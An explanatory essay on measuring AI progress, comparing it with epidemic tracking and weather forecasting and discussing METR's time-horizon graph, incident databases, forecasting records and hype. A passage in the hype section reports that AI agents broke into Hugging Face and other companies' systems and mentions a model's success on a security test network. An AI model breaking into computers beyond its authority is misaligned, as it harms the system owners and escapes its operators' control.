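In tracking AI, as in tracking disease, a low count can be falsely reassuring. Lipsitch recalls a news report from January 2020 that called flu a bigger problem than the new coronavirus. That was true at the time, but the number of coronavirus infections was growing much faster.

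Infections grow exponentially because each one causes more. If each infected person infects *R* others and this takes *g* days, then *N* new infections become

*N* × *R*^(*t*/*g*)

after *t* days. With *R* = 2.5 and *g* = 5, which are plausible values for early Covid, infections double about every four days, and 100 become more than 24,000 in a month. Nobody has to pay for this or decide that it should happen. Growth slows when people avoid each other or become immune. With *R* = 2.5, it stops when fewer than 40% of people can still catch the virus, because each infection then causes less than one more.

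AI models have improved because companies bought more chips, hired researchers and found better training methods, not because abilities spread from model to model as an infection spreads between people. Progress has been exponential partly because companies kept multiplying what they spent on it. If investors stopped paying for larger data centres, one of the main causes of progress would weaken. A better training method could make progress faster than the past trend.

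The trend can still be a good guide even if no mechanism guarantees it. Schrittwieser expected models to be able to complete tasks that take a full eight-hour working day on their own by the middle of 2026, and METR's estimates had passed that length by March. But the reason to trust that forecast was METR's data, and the comparison with Covid gives no further reason to trust it.

The comparison with disease would be much stronger if AI did most of the work of improving AI, because each generation would then speed up the next, much as each infection leads to more. This has started to happen, but human decisions still limit the pace of research. How much AI speeds up AI research is therefore one of the most useful things to measure, and researchers can't estimate it from the history of a virus.

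Adoption is more like an epidemic, since people often start using a tool because a colleague recommends it. Pavón objects that AI also has to get through purchasing rules, regulation and legal liability. Some British health boards, for example, ban AI tools. The share of people using AI also can't keep doubling. More than half of surveyed GPs already use generative AI, so that share can't double again.

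METR's time horizon also doubles much more slowly than Covid did in the example, about every 3.6 months rather than every four days. Governments had almost no time to run surveys or train staff in March 2020, but they can do both between one generation of AI models and the next.

Shumer and Schrittwieser also chose an alarm that turned out to be justified. In February 1976, American health officials faced one that didn't.

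### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought the strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The US health secretary told the White House that projections pointed to a million American deaths, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

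Vaccinations began in October, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December officials stopped the campaign after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then. Later studies found roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

Acting on a warning always has a downside, as in the cost-loss model, so the officials weren't necessarily wrong to act. A million deaths would have been about 460 for every 100,000 Americans. Even if a case of the syndrome were as bad as a death, a fully effective vaccine would have been worth the risk of the syndrome if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 0.2%. This calculation leaves out the money spent and the damage to public trust, and the figure of a million deaths was mostly guesswork.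 Still, preparing was reasonable in March. By October, the virus had not appeared anywhere else for months, so the case for vaccinating everyone was much weaker.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination program for the US government in 1978, criticized officials for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak before using it. Lipsitch suggests that urgent decisions should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify continuing them.

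Governments could handle AI warnings in the same way. Suppose an education ministry hears that AI will soon replace junior accountants. It could pay colleges to design retraining courses now, and wait to see whether employers hire fewer accountants before it cuts places on accounting degrees. If the warning is wrong, the courses will have cost a little money, whereas cutting the places at once could have left the country short of accountants for years.

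### When Google searches stopped tracking flu

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to get earlier warnings of flu. People with flu often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor, so Google used searches to estimate how many doctor visits were for flu-like illness. It could publish its estimates within about a day, while the official figures took a week or two.

During the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends' estimates reached more than double the official figure. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the system had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from two-week-old official figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

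One likely reason is that healthy people search for flu when it is in the news. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, so the same number of sick people could produce more searches about flu. The relationship between searches and illness had changed, even though the searches were counted correctly.

AI trackers depend on many such *proxies*, figures that stand in for something they can't measure directly. In a study of deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely people used the tools by counting how often GitHub users had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. After adjusting for this estimate and for media attention, they found a lasting increase in deepfake incidents in March 2022, about a year before the raw incident counts surged.

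A fraudster who pays for a ready-made deepfake app doesn't have to visit GitHub. If criminals moved to such apps, the bookmarks would understate how much they used deepfakes, and each use would look more dangerous than it was. The researchers got the same result when they changed how quickly old bookmarks lost weight, but that test can't show whether bookmarks still reflect use. The researchers would need to check the bookmarks regularly against something more direct, such as a survey of fraud victims or the apps' sales records. People found out that Google's flu estimates were wrong by comparing them with an official count.

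### When more diagnoses didn't mean more disease

Better data collection can mislead too. South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't include thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid scan as a cheap extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011. Deaths from the disease hardly changed, staying between 300 and 400 a year.

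Thyroid cancer diagnoses became 15 times as common, but deaths did not rise, as they should have if a dangerous cancer had spread that much. Doctors were finding small tumours that many people have and that would never have made most of them ill. Nearly all the patients were treated, and many had their whole thyroid removed and needed hormone tablets for life. After doctors publicized the problem in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

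Counts of AI incidents can rise for the same reason. If AI causes 1,000 harmful events in each of two years, and journalists report 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second, a database built from news stories will go from 50 incidents to 100.

### What the AI incident counts show

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He added that even some incidents that journalists cover don't reach the database.

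The counts also depend on what the editors have time to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a volunteer who would stop looking for further reports about an incident when they ran out of time.

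The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort the news and covers much more. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. On 20 October it listed about 18,489 incidents and hazards, compared with about 17,048 in an OECD count from mid-September. The total therefore grew by more than 40 a day, while the OECD's methodology page gives an average of 30. The increase may not reflect more harm. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, which could alter the total. The monitor may also count an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

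Duplicates can greatly distort a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles that described no particular case, one match remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD doesn't verify the news stories and says they probably cover only some of the world's AI incidents and hazards. It also says that stories about incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share makes the rising count less alarming, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI share prices, the share of stories about harm would fall even if just as many people were hurt.

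Other biases could hide a real increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that journalists may lose interest in AI failures as they become routine, so databases could miss more of them each year. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found no child's own account among 1,331 incidents involving children, because every report came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

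The comparison with thyroid cancer is also limited because most of the tumours were harmless, and many patients would have been better off if nobody had found them. Many AI incidents did real harm, and somebody in Kosovo may have benefited from Atherton's search. The databases are good for discovering what kinds of harm AI can cause, just as testing the people most likely to have a new disease is good for finding cases. But it is a mistake to use them to estimate how common each harm is.

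Sentinel workplaces could measure whether AI errors are becoming more common. In Atherton's roundup, 19 of the 148 new entries concern errors in formal records, including court filings that cite cases that don't exist. Suppose 100 law firms each checked 50 randomly chosen filings a month for invented citations. If the share of filings with at least one rose from 1% to 2%, the monthly count would rise from 50 to 100. An increase that large would be very unlikely to be chance, and the count wouldn't depend on how many journalists were writing about AI that month.

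## What weather forecasting teaches about tracking AI

Disease surveillance mostly counts what has already happened, while weather services also publish predictions and check them against what follows. People who track AI like the comparison to weather forecasting because people can make or use a storm forecast without wanting the storm. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) similarly describe *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is accuracy.

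### What makes weather forecasts useful

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, runs a system through which countries share measurements from the ground, the air and space. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) credits the system's success to decades of public work on observing networks, standard data formats and free exchange. Because every country codes its data the same way, a pressure reading from Kenya can go straight into a computer model in Europe. Forecasting centres run these models several times a day and compare the results with the weather that follows.

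A good warning also includes advice on what to do. An American tornado warning applies to a stated area and period, and the official advice is to take shelter immediately, as Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) explain in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. A new METR time horizon comes with no such advice, so a hospital manager who reads that it has doubled may not know whether to do anything.

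AI tracking also lacks a shared network. METR, the British institute and the AI companies mostly run their own tests, and the most detailed data on use stay inside the companies. In weather forecasting, by contrast, public agencies have often collected the measurements that private companies later used to train AI weather models.

### How to score a forecast

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a simple way to score probability forecasts. Let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average of

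(*p* − *o*)²

over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ana forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben says 90% on four days, including all three rainy ones, and 10% on the other six. Their scores are:

- Ana: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- Ben: (3 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09

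Ben does much better, even though one bad forecast accounts for nine-tenths of his score. Ana was right about how often it would rain, but her forecasts couldn't have helped anyone pick a dry day.

The Brier score also penalizes exaggeration. If Ben believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, he can expect a score of 0.21. If he says 100% to sound more impressive, he can expect 0.30. An AI executive who called every breakthrough certain would soon have a poor score, but executives rarely make predictions that anyone could score this way.

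Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable, because some questions are easier than others, such as whether it will rain in a desert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored predictions from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The predictions had a Brier score of about 0.21, only slightly better than giving every event a 50% chance. The scorer had to use some judgment to decide which predictions had come true.

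In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. On that question alone, their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84.

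These forecasters overestimated progress in making clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Individually, they did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no sign of beating the rule either. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events.

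The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

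Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard math problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
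| Score on cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks and worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they still predicted only about half the actual revenue. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. For the three ratings it raised, the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three questions are too few to judge their skill.

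Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of forecasts. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

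Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd also thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

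### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. This figure is the false alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong. It can be far higher than the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of occasions without an event that still got a warning. In the layoffs example, the false alarm rate was only 10%, but if layoffs came on 5% of occasions, about 70% of the warnings would be false, nearly the same share as for tornadoes.

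Many forecasters worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence for this in American casualty records. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, even after accounting for the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. But casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning.

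Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. Those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But they were no more likely to think false alarms were common. It's hard to see how extra false alarms would make people complacent if they hadn't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

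A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The false alarm ratio in their counties averaged nearly 90%, but they guessed that it was under 40%. The true ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. However, the survey relied on people's memories, and an effect was harder to detect because nearly all the counties had high ratios.

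Older research on hurricanes and floods also mostly found no cry-wolf effect, so the overall evidence is mixed. If Simmons and Sutter are right, a false AI warning wastes preparation and also means fewer people will act on the next warning, so an agency should reserve its strongest warnings for strong evidence. If Lim and colleagues are right, the agency can warn earlier, and fear of looking foolish is a poor reason to withhold a warning.

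False alarms about AI probably do more damage than false alarms about tornadoes. Sheltering in the basement takes a family half an hour, and they soon know whether the tornado came. Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when it didn't. A finance official who has spent £20 million preparing for layoffs that never came is unlikely to feel grateful, and everyone will remember the mistake at next year's budget meeting.

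A vague AI warning such as "AI will soon replace call-centre workers" can be repeated for 20 years without anyone being able to show that it was false. People can score a forecast such as "There is a 30% chance that call centres in this region will cut a fifth of their jobs by December 2027". The forecast also lets people with different costs make different decisions, as in the cost-loss model.

### Why AI is harder to forecast than weather

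Traditional weather models use equations for how air and heat move. Nobody has equations that predict what an AI model will be able to do after another year of research. Such equations may not be essential, since the newest weather models are AI systems that learn from past measurements instead. But those systems learn from decades of consistent records, over which the laws of physics haven't changed, whereas the records of AI progress are short and its causes keep changing. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often guessed a pace between the old and the new, which turned out to be too slow.

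Weather forecasters also get far more practice. A forecaster who issues one rain forecast a day gets 365 results a year, while the 2022 tournament produced 38 in about three years. Those 38 contain less information than 38 unrelated results would, because one improvement in AI can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

The most important predictions usually take the longest to check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters think AI will more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. We can't judge that forecast by their short-term accuracy alone, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

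AI systems could at least make forecasts more frequent. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about future events. By July 2026, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute had earlier estimated that this would happen in November. In another contest, professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A tracking group could now use AI to update hundreds of forecasts every day, but it would still have to wait for events to show whether they were right.

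Weather forecasters also have the advantage of stable units. A millimetre of rain means the same today as in 1950. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, one question could not be scored because OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from its list of risks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The expert panel asks when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. Relying on people's judgment is a reasonable way to handle a disputed term, but it measures opinion about AI rather than what AI can do.

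### When a forecast changes the outcome

People can close their shutters when they hear that a storm is coming, but the storm will be just as strong. But if a forecast of rising infections persuades people to stay at home, fewer of them will fall ill, and an accurate warning may look like a false alarm. Forecasts about AI can also speed up or slow down its development.

| What people forecast | Who can change it after hearing the forecast | Likely effect of an alarming forecast |
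|---|---|---|
| A storm | Nobody, though people can reduce the damage | The storm is just as strong |
| An epidemic | Anyone who can avoid infection or get vaccinated | Fewer infections |
| AI progress | Investors, developers and governments | Faster progress if it attracts money, slower if it leads to restrictions |

An investor who reads that AI will soon do a month's work on its own may fund a new data centre, and the extra computing power may help the prediction come true. A government might respond to the same forecast by restricting the most powerful models, or by subsidizing them for fear that a rival country will develop them first. Developers also respond to the measurements used to track AI. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies train their models to do well on it.

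Some AI forecasters want their forecasts to influence what happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* isn't a recommendation, but they hope it will start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. Forecasters can honestly want both to predict the future and to influence it, but meteorologists don't publish storm forecasts in the hope of changing a storm's path.

These responses make the Brier score less useful because it doesn't measure how a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals. The hospitals improve their security, no attack succeeds, and the forecaster gets a poor score of 0.64. Another forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will reach a certain time horizon. Investors then pay for the computers that make it possible, and the forecaster gets an excellent score of 0.04. The first forecast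 may have prevented harm, and the second may have helped cause what it predicted.

Forecasters could instead say what they expect under different decisions, such as the chance of an attack if hospitals install patches within a week and the chance if they take a year. But only one of these will happen, so no one can score the other forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the challenges that remain now that AI can match top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

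Climate may be a better comparison than weather, since it depends partly on what people do. In an essay for CEPA, a think tank, Nicklas Berild Lundblad proposes describing several possible AI futures, as climate scientists describe a world that is one, two or three degrees warmer. Governments could then try, for example, to keep job losses below a chosen level. Lundblad, who works for Google DeepMind, thinks any single country would find it hard to change AI's long-term path. He may be right, but a few companies, including DeepMind, decide which models to train next, and talk of an AI "climate" can make it sound as if nobody controls those decisions.

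The objection that tracking feeds hype is much stronger for AI than for weather. A meteorologist can't make a storm bigger by exaggerating it, but an AI company that predicts rapid progress may attract the money it needs to make that progress, long before anyone can check the prediction. An independent chart showing the same trend could help the company raise that money, even if the chart is accurate.

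Most forecasts were too low, which suggests that forecasters weren't exaggerating. That doesn't answer this objection, because a forecast can be too low and still attract investment. However, investors would have plenty of reasons to invest in AI without trackers' charts. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, which probably matters more to a pension fund than a time horizon does.

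## How tracking can amplify hype

*Hype* means claims or expectations about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or money. A careful measurement can turn into hype even if nobody lies. Researchers must choose what to measure, and one result may make a striking headline. People who repeat the headline tend to drop the result's conditions, and people with something to sell or warn about base further claims on the simplified version. The number can then influence investors and officials who have never seen the original study. METR's time-horizon graph went through all of these steps within a year of publication.

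### How METR's graph spread

METR mostly tests programming and AI research because it wants to know whether AI could take over the work of improving AI. That is a reasonable choice, but AI is unusually good at programming. Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, described its limits in a January note for METR (2026). He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, and a graph of that task would have attracted much less attention.

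Kwa also says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mainly writes tasks that AI can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. A task that AI won't master for 20 years is less likely to be included. This could make progress on the test look faster than progress on ordinary software work.

In a critique in Transformer, the AI researcher Nathan Witkin objects to METR's choice of which result to put first. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks, and a graph of those alone would have looked less impressive. Witkin thinks the graph spread because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". But Kwa and colleagues also reported results for the messier tasks in their paper and found that AI was improving on them at a similar rate, so the choice affected the height of the curve more than its slope.

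METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bottom of that range is below METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5. Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" about whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

Most people heard "about five hours". In February 2026, Grace Huckins described the reaction in an MIT Technology Review article that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". One Anthropic employee wrote, "mom come pick me up i'm scared", and another, a safety researcher, announced a change of research direction because of the result.

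News coverage soon dropped the caveats. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of tasks AI could complete, not how good AI was in general. Kwa had explained a month earlier that doubling the time horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over, because people may take longer to repair a failure on a longer task.

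More careful reporting also lost caveats. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026 carried by The Star, explains that the graph doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace. But it describes the graph as showing the length of task that AI could complete "reliably", when the usual figure is for a 50% success rate. According to Derek Thompson, METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins, "People are reading too much into the graph." Kwa told the magazine that "the hype machine" would strip out the caveats whatever METR did.

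Other groups then built on the graph. A few weeks after it came out, *AI 2027* used it to estimate when AI could do programmers' jobs, and assumed that the trend would speed up. The size of that speed-up matters a lot. According to Kwa, one setting in the *AI 2027* group's later forecasting model can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, published an essay in January 2026 called *2026: This is AGI*. It extended the trend until AI could do work that would take a human expert a century. METR's data can't support that claim, because projects that last months usually involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which the AI has to work with anyone. Kwa says METR therefore can't even tell whether an AI with a three-year horizon would still need feedback from a manager.

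Some people who reuse the graph have nothing to sell. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which is written for governments. But because investors, forecasters and officials all use the graph, many people will see it as part of someone else's argument.

The graph's effect on investment is harder to measure. The Times article says AI companies competed for the longest time horizon and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". It adds that saying the graph holds up the world's stock market "may be only a slight exaggeration", but it gives no evidence for this and may overstate the graph's importance. Measuring the effect would require comparing investors who had seen the graph with similar investors who hadn't, because AI companies'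 fast-growing revenue would have attracted money anyway.

There is better evidence that the graph changes specialists' minds. After the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned a forecast less than two months old, while writing "I don't take the specific number literally". Measurements are supposed to change people's minds, but the result is hype when people change their beliefs more than the evidence justifies.

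### The May and November 2026 updates

In May 2026 METR published an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the figure as at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements in this range were "unstable".

Many people on social media panicked anyway. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, objects to this reaction. He notes that even the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he considers "usually sober", worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus replies that the model had reached the test's limit only at a 50% success rate. It still could not do many tasks reliably enough to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. The 80% horizon that METR published that month was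 3.1 hours, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

Marcus also thinks much of the recent improvement came from connecting models to conventional software, such as programs that run and check code. If so, progress may be slower in work that software can't check. The post doesn't measure how much these tools contributed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Marcus's last objection is to extending the curve, since a baby that doubles its weight in its first four months won't keep doing so until college. One person joked online that time horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. From 16 hours, that would take 52 doublings, or less than 16 years at the pace METR measured in November. The trend has to stop at some point, but the argument doesn't show when. Six months after the panic, METR's longest horizon was about a working week.

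With METR's next big result, the problem was that outsiders could not see most of the evidence. In early November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually close access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main estimate, which was that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

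A year's worth of progress at the old rate takes just over nine months at 1.3 times that rate, and four months at three times. Mowshowitz reports that the study "updated many towards shorter timelines" and that "a naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. The post includes a caveat that the estimates could be wrong, but its title gives a year. Someone who saw only the title would not learn how wide the range was, or that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

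Headlines about METR's 20 November update varied in how much they left out. Newsroom America's headline, for its summary of MIT Technology Review's report, included both the gains and the weak results on judgment. Faisal's headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentioned neither the type of work nor the success rate.

The November update also got a calmer response from some critics. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more open-ended tasks, though he said much more work was needed. The next day, Naam called the resulting forecasts wrong but praised METR for trying to make its tests more realistic.

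### What critics of AI hype argue

The most direct criticism of this kind of news is *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published in September 2026 by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. It covers several months of announcements. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced mathematical breakthroughs, and an engineer who left Anthropic warned that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence.

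Gebru and Bender say that journalists repeated the companies' language, which presents software as a powerful mind. When experts looked more closely, the break-ins turned out to be mainly security failures, and the mathematics was less new than it had seemed. Gebru and Bender think the phrase "rogue model" helps a company by making its product sound powerful and by shifting blame from the company to the product. Saying that "a model escaped" makes the event sound like a natural accident, when a company was responsible for running software that broke into another company's computers.

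This is good advice for anyone who records AI incidents. An entry should include who ran the system, on whose computers and with what permission. The argument about security is only partly convincing, though. The autumn attacks in Britain used known weaknesses, but poor security probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest test network.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel argues that critics can also spread hype. In 2021 he coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology and presents them as dangers. For example, a company might say its advertising software can change what people want, and a critic might warn that the software controls minds, though neither has checked whether the advertising works. The company gets free publicity, and duller problems such as faulty products or bad working conditions get less attention.

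Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar complaint in their book *The AI Con*. According to Eye magazine's review, they distinguish "AI boosters" from "AI doomers" and accuse the doomers of exaggerating the industry's importance while ignoring the harm it does now. METR could look like an example of this. Its researchers' estimates of the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will start in 2026 range from under 1% to about 10%, according to the Times article, and a company could easily use such estimates to suggest that its products are world-changing.

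Unlike the critics Vinsel describes, METR tests the products, and some of its results have embarrassed the companies. The charge of criti-hype fits better when someone predicts a disaster from a company's claim or a single point on a graph. Even then, calling a warning criti-hype explains why it might spread but doesn't show that it is false, since a company's claim can be true and also be good advertising.

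Another criticism concerns the word "AI". Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. Karpf (2026) says in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* that it now covers ordinary machine learning, the most advanced systems and systems that don't exist, which is "pretty useful for the A.I. industry". Karpf's example is a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours, gave up email because Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam, and found that even the water and electricity supplies depended on AI.

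A survey that defined AI broadly enough to include spam filters would find that nearly every business uses it. A company selling AI agents could then quote the result as evidence that its customers' rivals were already ahead. Even if the survey's count were accurate, it would not show how many businesses use agents.

### The test in mathematics

Gebru and Bender's article appeared on 22 September, and the events of the next two months test how well it described what AI could do. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in 17 branches of mathematics.

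Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are that many other results depended on. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November the AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted both proofs.

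A proof checker can't determine whether a result is new or interesting, but these were famous open questions, so there was no published answer to copy. Gebru and Bender may have been right about the summer's results, but a research council that concluded from their article that AI wasn't yet doing much original mathematics would have been wrong within five weeks.

Zibrowius (2026), a mathematics professor, writes in *Disgusted by AI?* that AI is making progress "at an unimaginable scale". Zibrowius argues that mathematicians have always cared most about who proves a theorem first, and that AI companies have taken this to an extreme rather than corrupted mathematics.

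The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton object to the October release even if its proofs are correct. They argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read it, criticized it and connected it to other work. They call the release "industrial pollution" because it uses up so much of people's limited attention. If one expert needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years.

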